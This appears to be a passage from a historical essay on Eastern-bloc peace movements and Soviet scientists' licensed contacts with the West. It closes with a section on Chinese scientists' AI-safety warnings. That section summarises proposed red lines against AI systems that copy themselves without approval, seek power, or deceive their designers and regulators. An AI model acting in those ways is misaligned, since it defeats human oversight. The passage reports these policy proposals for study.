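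Ferenc Kőszegi, one of the activists, described the groups in *The New Hungarian Peace Movement*, an END pamphlet (Koszegi and Thompson, 1982). Most members were aged fourteen to twenty, and many were still at secondary school. He worried that the state council would absorb the groups or that outsiders would manipulate them, and he advised them to build up their own networks and talk openly with the West. E. P. Thompson spoke to one of the groups in Budapest and encouraged its members to abandon the language of the Cold War.

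By Hiroshima Day in August 1983, the council, the communist youth organisation and the police had almost eliminated Dialogue. Dialogue's members marched through Budapest that day in a piece of street theatre called the Funeral of the Known Soldier. They soon ran out of leaflets, and the police stopped them to check their papers. The notes to the photographs in Blinken Open Society Archives' *The Soviet Nuke is a Nuke Too (Cpg band)* add that the authorities would tolerate neither independence nor criticism of Soviet weapons, even from a group ready to cooperate.

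Dialogue was friendlier to the official committee than END was, and lasted little more than a year. Its members' youth probably made it easier to break up, because schools and the youth organisation had power over nearly all of them. Its offer to cooperate could not have solved the underlying problem, because Yuri Zhukov had refused to accept even a small Soviet share of the blame for the arms race, and a Hungarian council could hardly accept a partner that marched against Soviet missiles.

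### Charter 77 and the Prague Appeal

Charter 77 survived without an institution to protect it, which weakens any claim that independent groups needed one. It began as a declaration that people signed, so the police had no organisation to dissolve, but the state punished signatories individually. Petr Uhl, one of its founders, spent nine years in prison in all, according to the note introducing Uhl (1987), in *Lidská práva a politická revoluce*. The Charter outlived the communist government, but it never became a mass movement, and it took up the subject of peace late and cautiously, for the reasons Václav Havel gave in his essay.

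On 11 March 1985 the Charter's three spokespersons published the Prague Appeal, a letter to the peace congress meeting in Amsterdam that summer. By coincidence, Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party the same day. Signatories of differing political views had written the appeal together. Dienstbier, Kantůrková and Šustrová (1985), in *Pražská výzva*, presented it as the start of a discussion and invited criticism from anywhere in Europe or beyond. They hoped the debate would help clear the way to a united, democratic Europe of free citizens, and argued that only such a Europe could help build a peaceful life. The appeal proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiate an end to their military organisations, that American and Soviet troops go home, and that Germans decide for themselves whether to unite. Jaroslav Šabata had proposed much the same plan to Thompson two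 years earlier.

The Berlin Appeal asked East Germany's leaders to talk to their own citizens about schools and conscription. The Prague signatories had given up expecting anything from their government and understandably addressed foreign campaigners instead, but this left the government with no specific demand to grant or refuse. They influenced the Western debate. A draft of a later East-West memorandum, hejdanek.eu's *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords*, rejects the division into blocs and states that trust must grow above all between people, and "not merely on the diplomatic plane". The Trust Group had been making that argument since 1982.

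### The Polish military oath

Poland's movement began with Marek Adamkiewicz, a conscript and 28-year-old student activist who was willing to serve but refused to take the military oath because it contained a pledge of loyalty to the Soviet army. According to a news report from early 1986 preserved in the computer archive SAILDART (1986), he said he could not condone the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which Polish troops took part, or of Afghanistan in 1979. *Freedom and Peace Movement in Poland* reports that Poland's High Court had ruled in 1984 that refusing the oath amounted to refusing military service, which carried a maximum sentence of five years. In December 1984 a military court in Szczecin sentenced Adamkiewicz to two and a half years.

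Thirteen university teachers and students went on hunger strike for him in March 1985, in a church at Podkowa Leśna near Warsaw. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported it as news from a village. On 14 April, Freedom and Peace (Wolność i Pokój, or WiP) was announced in a Kraków church. Most of its founders came from the hunger strike protest and the student wing of Solidarity. Jan Rokita, a former student leader, had written its founding declaration, according to Litwińska's *Ruch Wolność i Pokój, czyli jak bez broni rozbroić imperium zła*. The declaration drew on the peace messages of Pope John Paul II, according to Chrzanowska-Pietrzak's *Ruch Wolność i Pokój*, and stated that there was no peace wherever states had built systems of repression. Racek and Havel had told Western campaigners the same thing.

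The movement turned this principle into three demands that officials could grant: a civilian alternative to military service, a different oath, and freedom for everyone imprisoned for refusing to serve. Jacek Czaputowicz, one of its leaders, recalls in Sojourners' *Intent on Democracy* that about thirty members returned their military registration cards in autumn 1985. That December a court sentenced one of them, 21-year-old Wojciech Jankowski, to three and a half years in prison.

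By September 1986 the movement claimed about 100 active supporters and some 10,000 signatures on its petitions, around eleven times as many as the Trust Group had claimed. The *Los Angeles Times* article "2 Peace Activists Reported Still in Jail" lists Konstanty Miodowicz, whose father led the government's trade unions, among the founders. Two members were still in prison after the government had freed its other political prisoners, which suggests the authorities took refusal to do military service more seriously than ordinary opposition.

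In the summer of 1988 Poland's parliament removed the reference to the Soviet army from the military oath and created civilian service. Reason's *Freedom and Peace Prevail* reports that fourteen Freedom and Peace members were still in jail for refusing to serve. Czaputowicz, writing in *Disarmament Campaigns* some months later, says that the state had freed the objectors. He also reports that 764 draftees had applied for civilian service within several months and that officials had approved 480, or 63%. Censors removed his article from a Polish Catholic magazine in November 1988.

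Freedom and Peace won more from its own government than any of the earlier groups. Its members were prepared to go to prison one after another for a demand the state could meet without giving up much, and the Catholic Church gave them places to meet and an authority to cite. But 1988 was also a year of strikes, and the government needed to make some concessions. The movement also didn't achieve restraint as Western campaigners understood it. Poles could now refuse to serve in the army, but nobody had removed a weapon from Poland. In *Challenging the Warsaw Pact from Within*, Feffer points out that Adamkiewicz objected only to the Polish army's integration into the Soviet alliance, not to the army itself.

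### Kazakhstan and the Semipalatinsk test site

From 1949 the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons on the steppe near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. Kruzman (2024), in *Long live the test ban*, counts more than 450 tests over forty years on a site of 18,500 square kilometres. After the partial test ban of 1963 the military moved all testing underground, but radioactive gas still escaped. Officials told the people nearby almost nothing, and the military blamed their illnesses on poverty and bad food. In Qalam's *Kazakhstan Is Still Paying the Price for Nuclear Tests*, Togzhan Kassenova, who wrote a history of the site, describes a clinic that opened in 1957, supposedly to treat a livestock disease but really to collect data on what radiation did to people.

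Nuclear tests on 12 and 17 February 1989 released radioactive gas, which Geiger counters detected at Chagan, a military settlement near the Semipalatinsk test site. A pilot from the air base there phoned Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known poet who headed the Writers' Union of Kazakhstan and sat in the Supreme Soviet, and told him that the cloud had drifted over civilian areas. Suleimenov was running for re-election, and on 26 February he used a scheduled television appearance to read a statement against nuclear testing and call a public meeting. Two days later thousands of people came to the Writers' Union in Alma-Ata, the republic's capital, whose hall held about 400. They founded an antinuclear movement and elected him chairman, according to the movement's own record, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement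 1989-1990* (1990).

The founders first called the movement Nevada, in solidarity with people living downwind of the American test site. Suleimenov also believed that Moscow would not stop testing while the United States continued, so he needed American allies to press Washington to stop too. The movement's activists visited the United States that summer and agreed on joint protests for the anniversaries of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

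During March more than a million people signed the movement's petition. Alexander Shatravka had collected fifteen signatures in Siberia in July 1982 and gone to a labour camp for it. The subject partly explains the difference, since a neighbour's cancer moves people more than a proposal for pen-friend bureaus. But nobody could have found out how many Kazakhs opposed the tests if the police had still been arresting people who collected signatures. By 1989 Gorbachev had loosened control over the press and informal groups, and candidates could compete for votes. Kassenova's article describes these freedoms as the window of opportunity for the Kazakh public.

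Nevada-Semipalatinsk was independent in the ways that mattered, because it chose its own leader, lived on donations and opposed a central state policy. But its leader, Suleimenov, was an insider with a union building, a seat in parliament and access to television, and officials joined him. One organiser recalls in e-history.kz's *Active members of the movement* that he and his colleagues founded the regional branch at a meeting of their medical school's Party bureau. Suleimenov told Dmitriyev (1989), in *Semipalatinsk-Nevada as Viewed by a People's Deputy of the USSR*, that the movement had no government money. He said officials felt shy and "don't pressure us much", though they denied the movement broad access to the press.

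On 6 August 1989 more than 50,000 people rallied near Karaul, a village where the authorities had made forty residents stay behind during the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953. They threw stones onto a pile, following a Kazakh custom of stoning evil. Members of the official Soviet Peace Committee visited the region that weekend and joined the movement's representatives in meeting military staff from the test site. In December the regional peace committee helped stage a public "trial" of the site and the military-industrial complex. The official committees had never opposed a Soviet weapon when doing so was dangerous, and they joined this campaign after others had started it.

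### Why the tests stopped

Moscow did not intend to give up Semipalatinsk in 1989. It resumed testing on 8 July after a pause of nearly five months, with the movement's representatives and journalists observing by invitation, and tested again on 2 September and 4 October. That month the coal miners of Karaganda, who had struck in the summer over working conditions and the tests, threatened to strike again. The military tested once more on 19 October. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) recounts that the miners and the movement's activists declared that this test had to be the last, and that all the republic's major enterprises would join them if it was not. Large demonstrations followed in Karaganda, Pavlodar and other cities. On 23 October Suleimenov put the movement's demands to the Supreme Soviet in Moscow, where the foreign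 minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, supported them.

The military never tested at Semipalatinsk again. Igor Krupko, a historian of the subject at a UNESCO centre in Almaty, told Sorbello and Fisk that the movement had stopped eleven of the eighteen explosions planned for 1989. The movement's chronology, which begins in mid-February, lists six explosions, close to the seven that Krupko's figures imply. In December Suleimenov said that the government had agreed not to carry out any explosions near Semipalatinsk before 1 January 1990, and he credited the strike threat.

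Other factors also contributed to the closure of Semipalatinsk. Gorbachev had already suspended all Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, then resumed them when the United States did not follow. He wanted arms agreements, and his government had let American scientists set up seismic stations near the site. Kassenova told Kruzman that plans to limit testing were under way before the movement existed, although she also said its legacy "cannot be overestimated", because a few more years of explosions would have done further harm. The Soviet military could also keep testing without Semipalatinsk because it had another site on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, where it carried out the last Soviet nuclear test on 24 October 1990.

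None of these explains why the explosions in Kazakhstan stopped that month. Arms talks would have favoured a joint moratorium with Washington, and the spare site had been available for decades. Moscow tested four times after the movement began and stopped only when miners threatened to shut down the republic's industry. The best explanation is that protest ended testing at Semipalatinsk, while Gorbachev's policy made protest possible and the government less willing to resist it.

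Suleimenov was also the first leader of a mass movement in the Soviet Union to answer the adversary objection in public. He told Dmitriyev that his country was strong enough to say "I've stopped explosions, so you stop too". He also called the theory of nuclear parity criminal, though he thought it had once been necessary. Six years after Gabriel Horn asked about a Soviet Greenham Common, Suleimenov's movement was a Soviet equivalent, and it was larger than the original. It formed more than a year after the superpowers signed the treaty on the missiles that the Greenham women were protesting against.

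### The closing of the site

The site did not close when the tests ended, and accounts differ about who voted to close it and when. Sorbello and Fisk write that the Supreme Soviet of the USSR resolved to close it on 20 November 1989. But in the interview with Dmitriyev, published at the end of December, Suleimenov said that Kazakhstan's own parliament had passed a decision and sent it to Moscow, and that "the ball is in its court". The movement's chronology also records only the Kazakh vote, which was held on 14 November and unanimously asked Moscow to decide. Moscow had probably not agreed to closure by then, since Kruzman writes that by early 1991 it was prepared to reduce the number of tests but not to end them.

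Kazakhstan's leaders had their own reasons to oppose the tests. In 1986 Moscow had imposed an outsider, Gennady Kolbin, as head of the republic's Communist Party, and troops had violently put down the protests that followed. Nursultan Nazarbayev replaced Kolbin in June 1989 and wanted more autonomy for the republic. Opposing the tests won him popular support against Moscow on an issue where Moscow was plainly in the wrong. In January 1990 he met the movement's representatives to discuss the site, and in May the republic's parliament passed a resolution to close it. That month the movement and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War held a congress for a test ban in Alma-Ata, attended by hundreds of foreign and Soviet activists, scientists and survivors.

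Nazarbayev closed the site by decree on 29 August 1991, eight days after a coup by Soviet hard-liners against Gorbachev collapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *Kazakhstan Closes Nuclear Testing Range* quotes the decree, in which he cited "the demands of the Kazakh public" and declared that Kazakhstan had done its duty in creating the Soviet nuclear arsenal. He also demanded compensation for the damage to people's health. A republic could hardly have shut a Soviet military installation on its own authority two weeks earlier. The movement had put closure on the agenda, but the failed coup gave Nazarbayev the chance to order it. By then, no tests had taken place at the site for almost two years.

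When the site closed, Nazarbayev credited the movement by name with a "huge contribution" to the struggle against it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement and the International Citizens' Congress*. Kamila Smagulova, a researcher at Leiden University, told Sorbello and Fisk that the usual public account still gives him most of the credit. Activists in Kazakhstan now want 19 October recognised alongside the date of his decree.

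After independence, Nazarbayev made Suleimenov an ambassador, which many people saw as a way to remove a possible rival from the country. The movement had achieved its main aim and lacked the money to keep up its contacts at home and abroad, and it soon lost its following. "We were forced to keep a low profile," Suleimenov said in 2021.

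## Soviet scientists as a licensed channel to the West

The Party let a few senior Soviet scientists discuss nuclear weapons with Americans for days at a time. This was a licensed channel, meaning contact with foreigners that a state permits to chosen insiders and can withdraw. The two most important channels, both run by physicists, were the Soviet group at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and a committee that Evgeny Velikhov set up in 1983. Velikhov did not answer the Trust Group's offer of help that summer.

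### Who went to Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had also signed, calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The organisers wanted them to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries.

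The Soviet scientists in Pugwash took part with their government's approval. Fabian Lüscher uses Russian archives to trace how the Party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, controlled the early contacts. It approved the reply to Russell's first letter, the delegation to a London meeting in August 1955 and the four men who went to Pugwash. Three of the four worked for the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, travelled as a translator and monitored the meeting for the KGB. According to Spencer's *Pugwash and the Bomb* (2007), the authorities stopped some invited scientists from attending later conferences, and the "interpreter" who came with the others sometimes changed what they said.

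Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the delegation, was a vice president of the Academy and had been a Party member since 1932. When Russell asked him in October 1956 about the uprising in Hungary, then two days old, he avoided the question, saying he could hardly give a correct account because he had no Soviet newspapers to hand and the English ones contradicted one another. After the first Pugwash conference, he told the Academy's leaders that there had been fierce political disagreements, without describing them, and stressed that scientists could still find a common language. He had to show that he had conceded nothing and that the next meeting was worth attending.

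American members of Pugwash also worried about their government and public. In 1960 several withdrew from a planned Moscow conference because they feared attacks at home during the presidential campaign, and the organisers had to postpone it. They agreed to keep their meetings "private, but not secret". According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), in the early 1960s the State Department barred some official advisers from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, and China's government controlled its own delegation. But Soviet scientists risked more. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who refused to work on the bomb under the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria, lost his post and stayed at his country house for almost ten years.

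The best evidence of Pugwash's influence concerns missile defences. Soviet members at first saw nothing wrong with such defences. The Americans worked hard to persuade them that each side was deterred by the other's ability to retaliate, and that a system able to stop missiles would undermine that deterrence. In 1972 the two governments strictly limited these systems in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then led the Soviet group and was asking the state to keep supporting it, claimed that Pugwash had also contributed to five other agreements. Spencer knew of no independent proof for most of these, but thought there was abundant evidence that Pugwash had influenced the ABM Treaty.

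### Velikhov's committee

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a space-based system for destroying missiles that critics called Star Wars. Soviet scientists wrote to ask their American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. In May, at a conference of the Academy, Velikhov launched the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. He was 48, a specialist in nuclear fusion and high-power lasers, and a vice president of the Academy.

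He had three deputies. Roald Sagdeev directed the Academy's Space Research Institute. Sergei Kapitsa, Pyotr's son, presented a popular science programme on television. Andrei Kokoshin studied American military policy at another of the Academy's institutes. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), said he at first took Kokoshin for a minder, there to keep politically naive scientists out of trouble (interview with Spencer, *Frank von Hippel (physicist), 1995*).

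The Party's leaders gave Velikhov his access. Sagdeev recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Yuri Andropov brought Velikhov into the Politburo's working groups on critical problems. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a visit to Britain. When Gorbachev took power three months later, Velikhov became a close adviser. By then his American partners had been talking to him for over a year without knowing whether anybody listened to him. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel says in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021).

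### What they left out

The committee's first weapons study examined American weapons. Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group estimated that a single layer of space-based defences would cost about $400 billion, and that an opponent could defeat it for 1 to 2% of that. A summary appeared in English in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984). Von Hippel noted there that the group had calculated from basic physics and cited Western journals such as *Aviation Week*. He saw no sign that it had used Soviet military data, although some of the committee's leaders may have had access to them. American critics with security clearances also avoided classified material, but they could quote a trade press, which the Soviet Union lacked. The two sides therefore discussed American weapons in detail and Soviet weapons hardly at all. Von Hippel thought this lent "tacit support"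 to Moscow's claim that it only responded to American deployments. He still considered the committee's leaders serious about arms control and did not dismiss them as propagandists.

Velikhov was more critical in private. Von Hippel (2013) reports that in 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences as grandiose as Reagan's, but the criticisms reached the leadership and not the public. In a 1986 interview, he said that the two countries' consultative body could easily settle the question of alleged Soviet treaty violations (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, 1986). By November 1989 he could write openly, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, that Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders to play down missile defence.

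The same limits applied to foreign guests. At a conference in Geneva, Anatoly Gromyko, a prominent committee member and the foreign minister's son, invited von Hippel to say anything he liked on Soviet television and promised not to cut it. Von Hippel began to explain why Western Europeans feared a Soviet invasion. The crew supposedly knew no English, but after about thirty seconds one of them jumped up and stopped the filming.

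### American instruments near Semipalatinsk

The Reagan administration refused to join the moratorium on nuclear tests that Gorbachev began on 6 August 1985. Its spokesmen said Moscow had just finished testing a new generation of warheads and that nobody could verify a halt.

Several people thought of sending private scientists to check. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov proposed a nongovernmental laboratory to detect explosions, adding, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, recall that Parliamentarians for Global Action had already commissioned a design from Charles Archambeau, an American expert on detecting underground tests. Von Hippel told Spencer that Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American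 environmental group, wanted to expose secret American tests in Nevada. Cochran hoped that a matching station in the Soviet Union would answer the charge that he was giving away only his own country's secrets.

In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel brought parliamentarians, a US Geological Survey seismologist and the NRDC to a workshop in Moscow. The parliamentarians would take part only if both countries stopped nuclear testing, and the seismologist could not act for a private project, so only the NRDC could go ahead. Velikhov needed permission, so he sent the Americans to Leningrad for the weekend while he lobbied Gorbachev, and got what von Hippel called "half a blessing". On 28 May Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

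The Soviet military strongly opposed the project, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), an account based on Kremlin papers. On 25 June six officials submitted a memorandum on the project, among them the foreign minister, the defence minister, a deputy head of the KGB and the minister responsible for making nuclear weapons. The Central Committee accepted the memorandum's recommendations on 9 July. The *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered the propaganda department to arrange an interview with him in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. The Americans began setting up the first station the same day.

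Velikhov later told von Hippel that many Politburo members had objected to the project, and that when Gorbachev asked him afterwards whether it should go ahead, he answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" The dates are consistent with his account, but the ministries had been considering the project for at least two weeks, so he had hardly brought the Americans in secretly. He described the project to the press as nongovernmental, and in *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a news report from that July, he says that the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently. The Central Committee had granted that independence and had also named the man in charge.

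The American team came from three universities in California, Nevada and Colorado (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). The first instruments sat on the surface at three places around the test site, one less than 100 miles away. Soviet workers then built permanent stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, with 300-foot boreholes to shield the seismometers from surface noise. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the borehole instruments would detect explosions on the site as small as a few tons. The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

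The agreement also provided for three stations in Nevada. But the American government would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites only if they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of a yield-measuring device that Washington wanted Moscow to accept. The Soviet side declined, and its seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988.

### What the stations showed

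The stations added little to what Washington could already learn about Soviet testing. In 1979 a seismic array in Norway had detected a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake. Von Hippel has described the explosion both as chemical and as nuclear. The borehole instruments would be perhaps a hundred times more sensitive, but the Americans did not plan to install them until January 1987, and Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February.

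The Soviet military had also obtained a condition that the monitors be switched off if testing resumed. In July, Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected Moscow to let them run anyway. It did not, and after each explosion the team needed a long time to get the stations working again. The Soviet leadership let foreigners verify its testing moratorium while it was observing it, but did not let them measure its tests.

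Even so, the Soviet government had let private foreigners bring their own instruments into a closed military region, after its negotiators had for decades treated demands for on-site inspection as a cover for spying. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one of the American seismologists says he strongly suspected that Moscow had motives other than science, and the order to the propaganda department supports his suspicion. The propaganda worked only because the Soviets had granted real access. On 8 August the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union held off too. Key moderates had seen the project as a possible change in Soviet attitudes to verification. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, and Congress did not force a halt to American testing until 1992.

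The project may also have helped to settle an older dispute. Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests that the two countries had agreed in 1974. Amramina and Pilipenko write in *Cоветско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, that stalled talks got moving again because these accusations were found to be mistaken. An American consortium with government funding later took over from the NRDC. It gave up the Kazakh stations but had about ten others across the former Soviet Union by 1995.

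### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

For *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista worked in Russian archives and interviewed activists and officials from both sides. He concludes that international networks of scientists and physicians sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened its moderates. Since power was centralised, a scientist who reached a receptive leader could see his idea become policy quickly, with nobody else able to block it. But if the leader was not interested, the scientist had no parliament, press or electorate to turn to.

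Gorbachev's government took six weeks to move from a signed agreement on the seismic project to American instruments on the ground, while supporters of a test halt in Congress needed six years to get one through the Senate. It could refuse just as quickly. On 7 February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret range in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had lasers able to attack satellites. Central Committee staff advised against it because visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was, and the proposal was refused five days later.

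Sceptics reply that Gorbachev would have acted without the scientists. He announced his moratorium before Velikhov made his suggestion in Copenhagen, and Khrushchev had stopped tests in much the same way in 1958. Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons came from the General Staff. Kremlin records discussed in a Hoover Press volume indicate that he and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev shaped his position for the Reykjavik summit that October, overriding important institutional interests. Other writers credit Reagan's hard line, a view that Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book, calls "conservative mythology". The scientists themselves also supplied much of the testimony about their influence.

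The sceptics are probably right about the general direction of policy. Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race and would have looked for ways to do so without Velikhov. Their case is weaker on missile defence. Soviet weapons designers had their own proposals for lasers and orbiting interceptors, and a leader alarmed by Reagan could easily have paid for them. Velikhov and Sagdeev advised Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures would be enough. Gorbachev called SDI "sheer fantasy" in September 1985, and over the next two years his government phased out most of the equivalent Soviet programmes. He might have cut them anyway to save money, but the committee had given him a technical argument for the cuts, which it had worked out before he took office. The stations in Kazakhstan probably would not have appeared in 1986 without Velikhov, who had to press for them against the military's opposition.

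### Sakharov, who had no licence

Andrei Sakharov had a stronger scientific reputation than anyone on Velikhov's committee and said what he thought in public. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Andropov, then head of the KGB, on Sakharov's behalf. Kapitsa's assistant typed the letter because Kapitsa did not trust the typist. Dissidents wanted Kapitsa to protest in public, but he dealt with the authorities only in private. Sakharov never knew about the letter, and Spencer thinks he was often unfair to colleagues who worked quietly for things he also wanted.

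The FAS had been urging American scientists to stay away from Moscow in protest at Sakharov's exile. In 1983 its leaders decided that he would want them to put the danger of nuclear war first, so they accepted Velikhov's invitation but put Sakharov on the agenda. On 8 December Velikhov testified about the effects of nuclear war on the climate at a forum that Senator Edward Kennedy had organised in Washington. Two days later Vitaly Ruben, a senior member of the Supreme Soviet, defended Sakharov's exile by calling him mentally sick. Sakharov, who unlike Velikhov could not travel, also warned Americans about nuclear war that year, in an article published in the United States in reply to the physicist Sidney Drell.

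Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, and early in 1987 Sakharov spoke at an international forum that Velikhov had organised there. The Soviet government was refusing to cut its long-range missiles unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. Sakharov said that SDI would collapse under its own weight and that Moscow should drop the condition. In Time's *Of Arms and Reforms* he writes that Velikhov and Kokoshin argued against him at length. But Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, recommended much the same as Sakharov in a memorandum that February. Gorbachev soon agreed, which cleared the way for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. Nobody can tell how much Sakharov's speech contributed. But he could criticise the policy in public while it was still in force, whereas the licensed scientists defended it until the government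 changed its mind.

### What a licence is worth

A government that licenses a scientist can replace him if it dislikes what he says, so his opinions are weak evidence of what it will do. A licensed channel is useful when it provides access or facts that the state could have withheld. Velikhov's channel did this on some occasions but not others. The same test applies to the senior Chinese scientists who now speak to the West about AI from a similar position.

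| Year | What Westerners got | What the Soviet state gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | A study of space-based missile defences | Nothing, since it rested on Western sources |
| 1986 | Seismic stations around Semipalatinsk | Entry to a closed region, but no readings of Soviet tests |
| 1987 | A visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar | The sight of a treaty violation |
| 1989 | Radiation measurements of a warhead on the cruiser Slava | Close access to a live nuclear weapon |
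| 1989 | A visit to the lasers at Sary Shagan | The secret that they were feeble |

The clearest success involved the radar at Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Washington called this one a violation, and a Central Committee official, Vitaly Katayev, admitted that it was in an internal memorandum of December 1986. In September 1987 Velikhov got permission to take members of Congress, Cochran and some journalists there. They took over 1,000 photographs, and nobody tried to stop them. They could see that the radar was unprotected against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long for directing a battle, so it was for early warning, as the CIA had privately concluded the year before. Its location still violated the treaty, which the Soviet government admitted in 1989.

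Velikhov finally opened Sary Shagan to Americans in July 1989. The visitors found ruby lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and a carbon dioxide laser of 20 kilowatts. The United States was then testing a laser in the megawatt range. When von Hippel's group showed pictures to American weapons experts, one exclaimed, "Toys!" The visit embarrassed both the Pentagon, which had advertised the lasers as a threat, and the Soviet officials who had kept them secret because of their poor quality.

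Like other insiders, Velikhov was not free to repeat military secrets, but he could take the Americans to see the radar instead of telling them that it broke the treaty.

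## Chinese scientists' warnings about AI

Several senior Chinese scientists have joined Western colleagues in warning that advanced AI could escape human control or even wipe out humanity, and four of them have done so repeatedly. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Like the leaders of Evgeny Velikhov's committee, they hold state posts and meet foreigners regularly. But they have signed demands that Beijing has not adopted, while Velikhov's colleagues avoided publicly backing demands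 that Moscow had not adopted.

### Who signed what

Most of the Chinese scientists' joint warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, a small nonprofit, organises these track-two talks, in which experts from different countries discuss policy without formally representing their governments.

| Date | Occasion | Signatories among the four | Main demand |
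|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Zhang, Zeng | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| October 2023 | Dialogue near Oxford | Yao, Zhang, Zeng | Coordinated global action on safety |
| March 2024 | Dialogue in Beijing | All four | Red lines for AI development |
| September 2024 | Dialogue in Venice | All four | Emergency agreements and verification |
| July 2025 | Dialogue in Shanghai | Yao and Xue took part | Safety tests and checkable red lines |
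| October 2025 | Call on superintelligence | Yao, Zhang | A prohibition, with conditions for lifting it |
| April 2026 | Dialogue in London | Yao, Zhang | Tests and delayed release for dangerous models |

The table lists only confirmed signatures, so a missing name does not mean that somebody refused.

Zhang and Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July 2023 Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. It wants to persuade Americans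 that China would cooperate, and *Promising Signals* includes only hopeful statements.

That October, Yao and Zhang convened the first dialogue with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by Russell's research centre, CHAI. Just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the press reported that several Chinese academics attending, including Yao, had signed a statement calling advanced AI an "existential risk to humanity". They wanted an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, instant shutdown procedures, and a requirement that developers spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. This was probably the Ditchley statement, which the organisers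 released that week.

The scientists made their most specific proposals in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or seek undue power. Nor should any system substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its designers and regulators about these abilities. The statement called for "domestic registration for AI models and training runs" above a certain size, and for developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. It also called on developers and government funders to spend "at least one third of their AI R&D budget" on safety. Its limit on self-improvement would still permit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more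 of the work of building better ones, so long as people approved each step.

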